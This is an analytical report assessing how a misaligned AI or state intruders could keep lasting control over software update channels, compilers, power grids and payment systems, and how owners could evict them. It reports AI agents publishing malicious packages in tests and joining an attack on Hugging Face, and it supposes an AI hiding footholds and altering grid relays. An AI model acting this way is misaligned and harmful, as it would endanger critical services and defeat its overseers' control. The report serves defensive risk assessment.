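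Even a successful takedown may leave footholds behind. In May 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation disrupted a network of infected machines called GlassWorm by taking down all four of its command channels at once. Since March, an intruder had controlled the developer's account behind October's false OVHcloud tool. Analysts link that compromise to GlassWorm, and say they are inferring its connection to the October attack. If they are right, the foothold outlived the takedown by five months.

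Users can sometimes do without the program. Agencies that disconnected Orion lost a monitoring tool, but their computers kept working. Windows is harder to give up, because nobody can replace it on every office computer in a week. Users can refuse its updates for a while, but this leaves newly discovered flaws unpatched. Refusing updates also doesn't remove any access an intruder already has, so it mostly protects users the intruder hasn't reached yet.

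### Whether the same channel can undo the spread

Of the five candidate systems, update channels are perhaps the most likely to give lasting control, because closing the channel doesn't remove what it delivered. SolarWinds stopped sending altered updates long before anyone discovered them, and the intruders lost no access as a result. The scale also makes eviction hard. By the foothold-survival formula, if each of 18,000 organisations had a 99.9% chance of removing a foothold, at least one would almost certainly fail.

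But the publisher can use the same channel to remove an intruder's foothold from any machine that accepts its next update, without knowing which machines are affected. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) describes a false update that reached nearly 3,000 web-hosting servers in about 70 minutes. The publisher's clean updates then removed what it had left behind. An intruder who depends on one alteration to one program could lose every foothold in a day.

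A corrective update works only if the machine installs it. Machines that crashed because of CrowdStrike's faulty update couldn't fetch the correction, and an intruder with administrative rights could deliberately block one. The publisher also can't undo what an intruder did outside its software. A clean version of Orion replaces the altered version, but it doesn't cancel a password the intruder copied or remove a second foothold in the customer's email system. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) therefore tells developers to treat the whole machine as breached when a package turns out to be malicious.

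The number of victims the intruder followed up before the repair arrived therefore matters most. At SolarWinds that was fewer than 100 out of a possible 18,000. This must be partly because skilled people had to choose and work through each victim. An AI running hundreds of copies of itself might pursue most of the 18,000, and if 1% of those deeper footholds survived, it would still be inside about 180 organisations. AI agents can already publish malicious packages, as Mythos 5 did during Anthropic's tests. No public case shows an agent following up thousands of victims one by one, but automated theft of credentials is a step towards it. Within about four and a half hours of the second LiteLLM compromise, in October 2026, the attacker was testing which AI models could be run with stolen Amazon credentials, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*.

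The repair also depends on machines continuing to accept the publisher's signature. An intruder who changed which key the machines accept could shut the publisher out of its own channel, and staff would then have to visit or reinstall each machine. None of the intruders described here did this. Repair would probably take longer than the ten days CrowdStrike took to reach 99% recovery, because nobody was undoing CrowdStrike's repairs.

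A publisher that still holds its key could probably remove one of today's agents from most machines within days, though stolen credentials would cause trouble for months. If the agent had the hacking ability of a state, SolarWinds suggests that it would take more than a year to be sure it was gone. Such lasting access doesn't necessarily give the agent lasting leverage. Footholds scattered across 180 organisations would let it try again, but it could stop something that a whole society needs only if some of those organisations ran a grid, a bank or a cloud. An assessor should therefore ask which other critical systems install updates from a given publisher.

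### Tools that corrupt what they build

A clean rebuild works only if the tools used for it are trustworthy. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, challenged the assumption that they are. He used the example of a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. Compilers are programs too, so somebody has to compile each new one with an older one.

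Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works. When it compiles a new compiler, it adds both alterations to the new compiler. Its author can then delete every trace of them from the source code. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, but rebuilding both from that source with the altered compiler will put the secret password back. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't entirely write yourself.

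Induc, a virus discovered in 2009, is a close precedent. It altered the Delphi programming tool so that programs compiled with it carried the virus to other programmers. The virus did nothing except spread, and spread for months before antivirus companies found and removed it.

David A. Wheeler answered Thompson with a test called diverse double-compiling, which he set out in 2005 and proved formally in his 2009 dissertation. Call the suspect compiler A and its source code s. The test needs a second compiler, T, from an unrelated origin:

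1. Compile s with T. Call the result X.
2. Compile s again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A will contain different machine code, because T translates source code differently. But both came from s, so if neither has been tampered with, they do the same job and should compile s into exactly the same file. An untampered A that was compiled with itself will therefore be identical to Y. If A carries Thompson's alterations and T doesn't, A and Y will differ. T can contain bugs or even malicious code, as long as none of it affects this test.

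The comparison works only if compiling the same source always gives the same file. A match shows only that A corresponds to s, so somebody still has to read s. Some programmers try to avoid the problem by building up from a very small program. In 2023 the Guix project, which distributes free software, showed that it could build its system from a 357-byte program that a person could check by hand, although a much larger system still had to run the process.

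Wheeler's compiler test is a convincing defence against a human intruder, who would have to corrupt several unrelated compilers in compatible ways. It is weaker against a superhuman agent, particularly if programmers had used the same AI to help write both the compiler under test (A) and the trusted compiler (T), because they would no longer have independent origins. A compiler stored on an offline disc since before that AI existed would restore that independence, but few organisations would think to keep one. The test also does not check for corrupted hardware.

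### Safeguards and how widely publishers use them

In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) found that the update systems of the time had little or no defence once somebody stole a signing key. They designed a replacement, The Update Framework (TUF), on the assumption that theft would happen. It uses separate keys for separate jobs, such as authenticating the files and confirming that the list of files is current. The most important jobs can require several signatures, and a top-level key, kept offline, can be used to cancel and replace the others. Engineers later adapted the design for cars as Uptane.

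| Safeguard | How it works | Use now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several keys | Machines accept an update only if enough keyholders sign it | Available in TUF systems, such as Amazon's Bottlerocket and Google's Fuchsia; in August 2026 one stolen npm credential could still publish many packages |
| Offline keys | The publisher connects its most powerful key only for rare tasks | Usual for top-level keys; everyday signing keys mostly stay within reach of the build system, though new commercial ones must sit in protected hardware |
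| Reproducible builds | Independent people compile the same source and check that they get the same file | Tor Browser, Bitcoin Core and most Debian Linux packages; rare for commercial programs, whose source is secret |
| Public logs | The publisher records each release in a list that nobody can quietly edit | Standard for the Go language since 2019; optional on npm and PyPI |
| Staged release | A few machines get the update first | Routine for Windows and the Chrome browser; CrowdStrike extended it to the kind of update that failed in 2024 only after that outage |

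Requiring several keys helps a great deal if thieves have to steal each one separately. *The giant security hole in auto-updating software* suggests six keyholders, any three of whom can approve an update. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and the thefts are independent, a thief gets at least three keys about 0.2% of the time. Extra keys increase the risk when any one of them is enough to approve an update. A Debian user whose essay appeared on MacSurfer found that one machine accepted updates signed with any of nine keys. On the same assumptions, a thief has a 37% chance of getting at least one of them.

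It is hard to keep keyholders independent in practice. LiteLLM used to require approval for each release from an account locked to one device. In October 2026 it relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. An attacker who already controlled the owner's account used that account to steal two engineers' access, then started a release as one and approved it as the other. The false version was available for 101 minutes and was downloaded about 49,000 times. An assessor should find out whether one intruder could reach all the keyholders through the same system.

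Keeping the signing key offline would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the company itself signed the altered program, Orion. Reproducible builds address that gap by letting others compile the source and compare the result with the released file. Anyone compiling Orion from the intended source would have got a different file, but only SolarWinds had the source. Public source isn't always enough, because the release package can differ from it. Part of the xz backdoor was in the release package but not in the public source repository, so distributors who rebuilt from the package would have reproduced the backdoor.

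Public logs make it hard to secretly send one victim a special version of an update. Investigators can use them to check what was released and when, but not whether it was safe. Some of ChainDrop's infected packages carried valid proof of origin because a legitimate publishing process had produced them.

Waiting to install updates is the simplest protection for users. Microsoft recommends a setting in npm's latest version that ignores releases until they reach a minimum age. A one-day delay would have blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Tensorlake and OVHcloud's tool, all of which lasted less than two hours. It would not have stopped xz, which lasted five weeks, or SolarWinds. A delay also holds back urgent fixes, including the clean update that removes an intruder. Publishers can exempt emergency updates from the delay, but an intruder with the signing key can then label its own update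 an emergency.

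## Assessing power grids

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must match what customers use from second to second. Most stations contain heavy generators that all turn in step, which gives the current a frequency of 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The generators slow down and the frequency falls when customers use more than the stations supply, and the generators speed up when customers use less. Automatic controllers at the stations correct small changes within seconds. Voltage, which acts rather like pressure in a water pipe, also has to stay within limits across the grid.

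Engineers in control centres do the slower work of forecasting demand, telling power stations how much to generate and choosing which lines carry the power. They rely on measurements from substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage, and they can open or close a substation's circuit breakers (large switches) remotely. An intruder in the control centre might give the same commands or alter the measurements.

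Each protective relay monitors a line or machine and, without instructions from the control centre, opens a breaker within a fraction of a second if the current, voltage or frequency leaves its safe range. This stops expensive equipment from burning, but it can also cause a cascade, in which a failure spreads through the grid. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts to neighbouring lines, and their relays may then disconnect them too.

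In August 2003 a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room. The operators still had full authority over their lines, but they lacked the information to use it, and for more than an hour they didn't realise how serious the problems were. The cascading failure that followed cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Knake's *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* puts the outage at four days and the cost at $4 billion to $10 billion, though many customers got power back sooner.

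### The Iberian blackout and how operators restart a grid

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal, home to nearly 60 million people, lost all their power in a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds. In its final report in March 2026, an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected in quick succession (ENTSO-E, 2026). Each disconnection helped push the voltage higher, which led more generators to disconnect. ENTSO-E's board chair had already said that the findings didn't point to a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. But about five months after the blackout, investigators still couldn't explain some of the first losses, partly because some power station operators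 lacked the data. An intruder's part in a blackout could be just as hard to establish.

Restarting a grid after a total blackout is called a black start. It is slow because most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Operators begin with the few stations that can start alone, often hydroelectric ones, and use them to power up a line to a larger station. They reconnect customers a little at a time so that demand keeps pace with supply. Once several of these working patches, called islands, are steady, operators match their frequencies and join them. Operators need working telephones and data links throughout, which a later section examines.

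According to Power Peak Digest, Spain had eight electrical islands running by 15:30, three hours after the collapse, although some first attempts failed and certain lines kept disconnecting. FAU (2025), a German university, notes that the operators used hydroelectric stations and help from France and Morocco. Portugal's high-voltage network was fully back after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the last supplies returned after around 17 hours. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00 the next day.

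The Iberian restart is the best recent measure of how fast a large grid can recover when nobody is sabotaging the work. The operators could trust their screens and switches, and they had working grids next door. After an intrusion, staff would have to check equipment before relying on it, and operators of neighbouring grids might hesitate to reconnect. Digital Substation reports that the European panel recommended black-start tests. An assessor should ask whether operators have tried one with the control centre's computers disconnected.

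### What crews can do by hand

In December 2015 attackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes the attack to a Russian military cyberwarfare unit. The attackers had been inside the electricity distributors' office networks for months and used the control systems to open breakers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours. The attackers had also damaged equipment linking the control centres to the substations, and the control centres still weren't fully working more than two months later.

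A year later, an attack on one large substation blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour before crews again restored power by hand. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which could have made reconnecting the lines dangerous, but this attempt failed because the program contained mistakes. UC Santa Cruz (2024), a study of this family of malware, describes such attacks as far less serious than the collapse of a whole system, because operators can fix the problem on site and reconnect.

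Manual control works well for some parts of a grid and badly for others:

- Crews can usually open and close breakers at substations that have local controls. Staff at many hydroelectric and older fuel-burning stations can also run their machines from the site, and operators can telephone instructions to cut off a district when power is short.
- Nobody can do a protective relay's job by hand, because a person is too slow. Nor can people directly balance thousands of small wind, solar and battery sites, whose electronics follow software.

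Knake cites a SANS Institute report crediting manual control with largely limiting the harm in Ukraine. Writing in 2017, he added that most experts thought switching to manual control would be difficult in the United States, where some newer equipment might not have manual controls. The country had about 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations.

The number of crews also limits this override. Suppose a utility has 600 substations and 60 crews, and each visit takes two hours including travel. Visiting every site once would then take 20 hours. If the remote controls are still unsafe after that, crews have to stay at the important sites or keep going back.

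### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers disrupted communications with the sites but did not interrupt the supply of electricity or heat. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes the aim as purely destructive and compares the attacks to arson. CERT Polska linked the attackers to Russia's security service, the FSB.

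That account was incomplete. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August that attackers had also hit a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats its water. The plant's staff reacted quickly, so the outage was short and residents kept their heating. Investigators then spent more than three months working out how the attackers had got in, and until they did, the plant's owners couldn't be certain they had closed the way in. The weakness the investigators found was common in Poland and, they believe, in other countries.

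| Event | People without power | Time without power | How service returned | Control the attackers kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | More than 200,000 | Up to about six hours | Crews closed breakers by hand | None reported |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv | About an hour | Crews closed breakers by hand | None reported |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Nearly 60 million | Up to about 17 hours | Black start, with help from neighbours | No sign of an attacker |
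| Poland, December 2025 | None reported | A short outage at one plant | Plant staff restored production | None reported |

Small energy sites may become a bigger weakness as countries build more of them. Cyber Daily quotes the security firm Dragos as saying that these sites are more numerous than the targets in Ukraine, need extensive remote connections and often have less spent on their security. Cyber Daily also says Poland was lucky because more than half of its grid ran on coal and lignite stations, whose heavy generators resist sudden changes. That is plausible, but the Iberian blackout doesn't support it. UKERC rejects the claims that too much renewable energy or too little spinning machinery caused that blackout.

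### How large an attack would have to be

In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined whether AI could help people cause $100 billion of damage through a cyberattack on the US grid. GovAI estimates that this would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, and that such a blackout would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

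GovAI's threshold, 100 million people without power for 168 hours, equals 16.8 billion person-hours. That is about 14,000 times the size of Ukraine's 2015 blackout, which comes to about 1.2 million person-hours if 200,000 people lost power for six hours each. The Iberian blackout reached at most about 1 billion person-hours, a sixteenth of the threshold.

GovAI considered two ways this could happen. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout and then keep it going. Damaged equipment stays damaged after the attackers lose all access, so this doesn't require lasting control. But to sustain a blackout without damaging anything, they would have to keep defeating repairs for days while the owners fought them, which is lasting control by the definition used here.

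GovAI concludes that the constraint most likely to stop the attack on either path is the operational capacity to coordinate diverse abilities against dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical skill. It therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly precautions aimed specifically at grid attacks. An AI that enabled low-skilled people to carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks elsewhere. The strongest states may already be capable of it, but the prospect of retaliation seems to deter them outside open conflict. GovAI thinks a $10 billion attack would be qualitatively easier and might make a more useful warning threshold.

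A misaligned AI could change both parts of this argument. It has no territory to retaliate against, though it needs electricity itself, which a later section takes up. Running many copies would also help it most with coordination. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but that was a single organisation. To attack a grid, they would have to understand different equipment at many companies and coordinate their actions. Neither Frenos's planning exercises nor AISI's simulated networks tested that, so today's agents may or may not be able to do it.

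Attackers need less coordination when their targets use identical equipment. One night in October 2026, attackers used weaknesses in internet-connected refrigeration controllers to spoil food at hundreds of French supermarkets, and some shops reported fires. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* notes that nobody has confirmed that AI was involved, and that compromising one kind of controller doesn't mean attackers could easily take over a grid. Grid equipment varies considerably in age and make, but an assessor should still count how many substations share a type of controller, a supplier or a remote maintenance service.

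### The Lloyd's scenario and its assumptions

An older and more alarming estimate comes from a 2015 scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. Attackers knock out 50 of the almost 700 generators in the north-eastern United States, causing a blackout of about four days. Fortune (2015) puts the economic damage at $243 billion, rising to about $1 trillion if the attackers disable 100 generators. The blackout affects 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Power Magazine puts the damage at $223 billion and adds that some areas, including New York City, have intermittent blackouts for weeks.

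| Assumption | GovAI | Lloyd's, smaller case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People affected | About 100 million | 93 million |
| Length of blackout | About a week | About four days, with later interruptions |
| Damage | $100 billion | $243 billion |
| Damage per person-hour, by simple division | About $6 | About $27 |

The last row divides the damage by the number of people and the length of the main blackout. This overstates the Lloyd's cost per hour because it ignores the weeks of interruptions. The Lloyd's total also includes knock-on losses across the wider economy. The gap still matters, because at $27 per person-hour, a blackout of 93 million people would reach $100 billion in about 40 hours instead of a week. The 2003 blackout cost $2 or less per person-hour if everybody was without power for all four days. Many weren't, so the true figure was higher, but it would have to be much higher to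 match Lloyd's.

Lloyd's also assumed that the attackers had solved the problem GovAI considers hardest, since they damage 50 generators in one operation. It assumed a slow recovery too, though more than 90% of the region's generators would be undamaged and the Iberian operators restarted a whole peninsula's grid in under a day. Unless the attack came when demand was near its peak, American operators could probably supply most customers fairly soon and ration power to the rest. Knake expected a large attack to cause outages of days in most places and up to several weeks in some.

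In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) considers a large-scale attack extremely difficult and uses the experience of hurricanes to question whether a long blackout would cause widespread unrest. Hurricanes are good evidence of how people live without electricity, but people might react differently if they knew somebody was keeping the power off.

### Damage to large transformers

Damage to large transformers could prolong a blackout long after an intruder has lost access. These transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order for a particular site. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that they can take years to replace. The International Energy Agency reported in early 2025 that buyers were waiting up to four years for large transformers, and that average waits had almost doubled since 2021. That summer, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average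 US wait at about two and a half years and expected US supply to fall roughly 30% short of demand. New data centres and power lines need transformers from the same factories, so an assessor should ask the utility for the delivery dates on its current orders.

Spares can shorten the wait. Some American utilities share them. In a 2012 government trial, crews moved spare transformers from Missouri to Texas and had them running within a week. Repairs can be much quicker than replacement. In 2013, gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation. The utility supplied customers by other routes and repaired the substation in 27 days.

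Both examples involved a single site. Suppose a hypothetical country has 20 suitable spares and factories can deliver two more a month in an emergency. Losing 15 transformers would mean a few difficult weeks of transport and installation, while losing 60 would mean waiting 20 months for the last replacement. An assessor therefore needs to know how many spares fit the critical sites, not just how many exist. Knake mentions one scenario in which the loss of nine transformers could cause widespread outages.

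It is uncertain whether a cyberattack could destroy dozens of large grid transformers. Protective relays are meant to prevent such damage, and no publicly reported cyberattack has destroyed even one. In 2007 US government researchers wrecked a generator by remote command, but they had switched off its protection. The experiment showed that a computer command can break heavy machinery, but not that an intruder could get past working protection at dozens of sites.

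Even if an AI could destroy grid equipment, it would cause lasting harm without gaining lasting control. Stix and colleagues compare their scenario of an AI that locks administrators out to Hurricane Maria, which left people in Puerto Rico without electricity for months and did an estimated $90 billion of damage, or 87% of the territory's yearly economic output. Ukraine's energy system suffered 1,225 attacks in 2025, more than in the previous three years together, according to Power Magazine. One strike in November involved hundreds of drones and missiles and cut power across five regions. Storms and missiles can do this damage without controlling the grid's computers. An AI that burned out a transformer could no longer bargain over it, and would need continued access to others to threaten more damage.

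### Hidden access kept for later

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group named by Microsoft, is the clearest public case of intruders who may be saving their access for a crisis. Microsoft and US agencies exposed the group in May 2023. In February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that it had compromised organisations in energy, water, transport and communications, and kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to reach industrial equipment and disrupt it during a conflict. China denies responsibility.

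A small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, was one of the victims. The group had been in its network for more than 300 days when the FBI alerted the utility in late 2023. The utility then removed the intruders and redesigned its network. The intruders had gathered information about the equipment but never cut anyone's power. Their control was not lasting, because it ended once the utility knew about it.

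The answer is less clear for the country as a whole. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, reports that Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, believes hackers have probably already entered networks and are lying in wait, almost three years after the government made Volt Typhoon public. If intruders had a foothold in each of 200 utilities, and each utility had a 98% chance of removing it, about four would still have an intruder. But an intruder in a small utility's office computers would still be far from controlling its breakers, and access to four of 3,300 utilities would fall far short of control over the national grid.

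Even limited access to a grid can be useful to an attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which a leading state wants a "credible, quickly-activatable option" to black out part of the US grid during a crisis. About 1 million customers lose power, a scale the state chooses to damage public confidence without provoking unequivocal retaliation. A misaligned AI might also prefer a small attack it could be sure of carrying out.

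The attackers who struck industrial controllers in 2026 used their access openly. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, describes a series of attacks on US water systems that changed the water pressure in some towns and led officials to advise people to boil their water. Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days, without affecting the country's wider supply. US officials warned in August that attackers were using an AI-generated script against a common type of controller. The experts Sabin interviewed said AI had reduced the time and expertise such attacks require but had not fundamentally changed how attackers get in.

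The British plant's type and the devices involved remain unknown, so nobody can say whether the owners needed four days to remove the intruders or only to restart the plant safely. Either way, the shutdown gave the attackers little leverage, because the grid is built to keep working when one plant stops.

### How long an intruder could hold a grid

Grid owners notice a blackout immediately, but they may take months or years to find an intruder who has not yet acted. It is harder to estimate how long falsified readings would go unnoticed, because the operators' screens may also show false data, as Booz Allen's tests suggested. Operators need some measurements that don't pass through the control system, such as meters that a crew can read and report by telephone.

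Grid owners' main advantage over a misaligned AI is that their crews can cut substations' remote connections and operate many breakers by hand. This would probably take hours for one utility and days for a region, if enough trained staff were available. Rebuilding the system so that it is free of compromise takes much longer, since owners may have to check or replace equipment at hundreds of sites. Ukraine's distributors were still doing this months after customers had their power back.

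Almost nothing can substitute for a grid. Hospitals and telephone exchanges have backup generators, but most of these generators need more fuel within days. Most rooftop solar panels can't supply their own building during a blackout, because they feed straight into the grid.

Electricity doesn't carry software, so capturing a grid wouldn't give an intruder access to customers' machines. But an intrusion could spread between utilities through shared suppliers, maintenance connections and identical controllers.

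Today's AI agents might black out a poorly protected utility, but its crews would probably regain control within a day or two. An AI agent with state-level hacking skills could stay hidden in a grid's systems for years before acting. The grid's owners could then restore much of the supply by hand within days, but they could face months of searching for the agent's remaining footholds, and it might use any they missed to cause another blackout.

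A superhuman agent might alter the settings of protective relays across a whole region before anyone noticed. Crews could still disconnect those relays from the network, but they couldn't safely run the lines at full load until they had checked each relay. The grid's owners could end the AI's control fairly quickly, but only by accepting rationed electricity for weeks or months.

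## Assessing payment and settlement systems

Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio owes $50 million to a supplier that uses a different bank. The manufacturer tells its bank to pay the supplier, and the bank checks the request and deducts the money from the manufacturer's account. The bank then sends a payment order to Fedwire, the system for large payments run by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Both banks keep their own money, known as reserves, in accounts at the Federal Reserve. Fedwire moves $50 million from the first bank's reserves to the second's, and the second bank credits the supplier.

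The euro area's equivalent is T2, which the European Central Bank (ECB) runs with four national central banks. In 2025 it settled an average of 431,067 euro payments a day, worth €1.93 trillion, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. At that rate, T2 settles payments equal to the euro area's yearly economic output in about eight days.

Many payments also involve a messaging network or a clearing house. SWIFT, a messaging network, carries payment instructions between banks but doesn't move the money. A clearing house adds up what its members owe one another so that they pay only the difference. If bank A owes bank B $900 million and B owes A $850 million, a single payment of $50 million settles both debts. CHIPS does this for dollar payments and CLS for currency trades. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) reports that each handled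 about $1.7 trillion a day in 2018 and that both relied on Fedwire to settle the remaining balances. An intruder who stopped Fedwire would therefore also hold up CHIPS and CLS.

A Fedwire payment is final once the money moves. The sending bank can't cancel it, even if it made a mistake or goes bankrupt an hour later. This rule lets the receiving bank use the money at once, but it also makes a fraudulent payment as final as an honest one. The victim can ask for the money back, and a court can order the recipient to return it, but that takes a new payment, and the recipient may have spent the money by then.

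### Why corrupted records are the hardest to undo

An intruder could stop payments, steal money or corrupt the records of who owns what. Stopped payments wait in a queue, and ownership doesn't change in the meantime. After a theft, accurate records still show how much is missing and where it went first. If the records are false, the owners no longer know what to restore.

The damage also grows with time, because genuine payments come to depend on false balances. Suppose an intruder adds $10 million to one company's account and takes it from thousands of others. The company pays its staff, who pay their rent, and the landlords repay their loans. Restoring a backup from before the theft would reverse it, but would also erase all these genuine payments.

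False entries in Fedwire's own accounts would probably be found quickly, because the sending and receiving banks keep their own records of each payment and compare them with the Federal Reserve's. Customers' accounts at a single bank are more exposed, since the only independent record may be a statement that nobody has read. Eisenbach and colleagues call reconciling corrupted data "an unprecedented task" and warn that legal uncertainty could greatly lengthen the recovery.

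### How far one bank's failure to pay would spread

Eisenbach and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied how a cyberattack that stopped one large bank from paying would affect other banks. They used records of Fedwire payments in 2018 and of each bank's end-of-day reserves. Banks sent an average of $2.8 trillion a day over Fedwire that year, and the five busiest banks sent almost half of it.

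The economists replayed every day of the year with one change. One of the five busiest banks received payments as usual but sent none. This could happen because Fedwire credits a bank as soon as the sender's order goes through, whether or not the receiving bank's computers are working. The attacked bank would soak up money that other banks were expecting to get back. The economists counted another bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day fell below this threshold:

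threshold = average over the previous 30 days − 2 × standard deviation over the same days

The standard deviation measures how much a bank's reserves normally vary, so an impaired bank had far less money than usual.

On average, only 6% of banks were impaired, but they held 38% of the assets of all banks other than the one attacked. The biggest banks mostly pay one another, so they suffer most when one of them stops. An attack on a technology supplier that served several large and medium-sized banks impaired banks with 60% of assets. On 23 of the 250 working days, stopping a well-chosen group of small banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, would have impaired one of the top five banks.

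Other banks might also protect themselves by holding back their own payments. When the economists added this reaction, the share of impaired banks rose by only about 1%, but the withheld payments, excluding the attacked bank's, averaged three-quarters of a day's US economic output. A longer outage made a bigger difference, increasing the total shortfall from $122 billion to $1 trillion if the attacked bank couldn't pay for five days.

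These figures are better read as an estimate of how much help banks would need than as a forecast of collapse. An impaired bank is short of cash but not necessarily bankrupt, and the model leaves out emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, which can create the money it lends. But lending wouldn't help the attacked bank work out which customers should have received which payments.

### How central banks completed the day after outages

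On 24 February 2021, all 14 of the Federal Reserve's payment services failed. Banking Dive (2021) reports that staff noticed the problem at 11:15 a.m., and that human error had set off automated data-centre maintenance during business hours. Fedwire was down from about 12:40 to 3:15 p.m., according to the Associated Press (2021). The Federal Reserve extended the deadline for cash orders and asked banks to check whether payments attempted around that time had gone through, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal Reserve services experience widespread outage*.

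The euro area had a longer outage on 27 February 2025, when a storage component failed along with the mechanism meant to take over from it. *On the treatment of settlement fails*, by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, says the disruption began at 08:07 for T2S, which settles securities trades, and at 10:15 for T2. Settlement resumed at about 18:00, so T2S lost nearly ten hours and T2 nearly eight. The ECB's annual report gives ten hours for T2 and eight for T2S, which seems to swap the two figures.

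Much of the delay came from a wrong diagnosis. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that staff first blamed errors in the shared database. They held off switching to the backup because they feared copying the errors to it, and searched through transactions by hand. They didn't identify the faulty hardware until the afternoon. If an intruder had corrupted the database, that fear would have been justified, and staff might have had no clean system to switch to.

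An emergency channel stayed open, but banks had to enter each payment manually, and only a few dozen went through. The ECB extended the business day and closed it by midnight. Clearstream's *T2S* (2025) records that the deadline for one kind of securities trade moved from 16:00 to 22:00. Staff worked into the early morning to clear the queue. More than 15,000 people in Greece, mostly elderly or poor, still got their welfare payments late, and many people in Austria got their salaries and pensions late.

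When T2's predecessor failed in October 2020, its backup wouldn't start, and the ECB didn't close Friday's business until after 3 a.m. on Saturday, according to Finextra's *Target2 experiences total system failure, SEPA payments delayed*. The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026) describes a 40-minute outage on 6 July 2026, caused by a software update that had also caused an outage a week earlier. A reasonable baseline for the length of an accidental outage is therefore 40 minutes to ten hours. Nobody gained anything from these failures. The two longest, in 2020 and 2025, ended when staff moved the system to another site.

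### Two thefts, with and without an authority to appeal to

In February 2016, thieves whom the US government links to North Korea sent false SWIFT messages in the name of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, requesting payments of nearly $1 billion from its account at the New York Fed. The Fed made five payments worth $101 million and held back the rest. Another bank queried a misspelt name on a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka, and that money came back. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos, though a casino operator later returned about $15 million.

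Bangladesh Bank fairly quickly recovered about a third of the money that left its account, and the New York Fed had refused to send a much larger sum. The thieves had been in Bangladesh Bank's network for about a year, but their power to send payments ended within days, once staff found the false messages.

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI again blamed North Korea. Most of the money was ether, a currency whose ownership records are kept on thousands of independently run computers. Bybit discovered the theft almost immediately, and anyone could watch the thieves move the money between public addresses, but no authority could reverse the transfers. Some companies froze the funds that reached them. In April, Bybit's chief executive said that just under 4% of the money was frozen and investigators had lost track of about 28%.

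In 2016 most of Ether's users agreed to undo an earlier theft by adopting an altered record that returned the stolen money, while a minority kept the original record as a separate currency. Some people called for a similar reversal after the Bybit theft, but Ethereum developers rejected the idea, partly because it would also have undone many unrelated transactions.

The thieves lost access to Bybit's remaining funds when the exchange secured them, but they kept most of what they had taken. Their control of that money was lasting because it continued despite Bybit's efforts to end it. It gave them no leverage over a payment system and little over Bybit, which borrowed and bought enough ether to cover the loss within three days and kept paying customers who wanted to withdraw.

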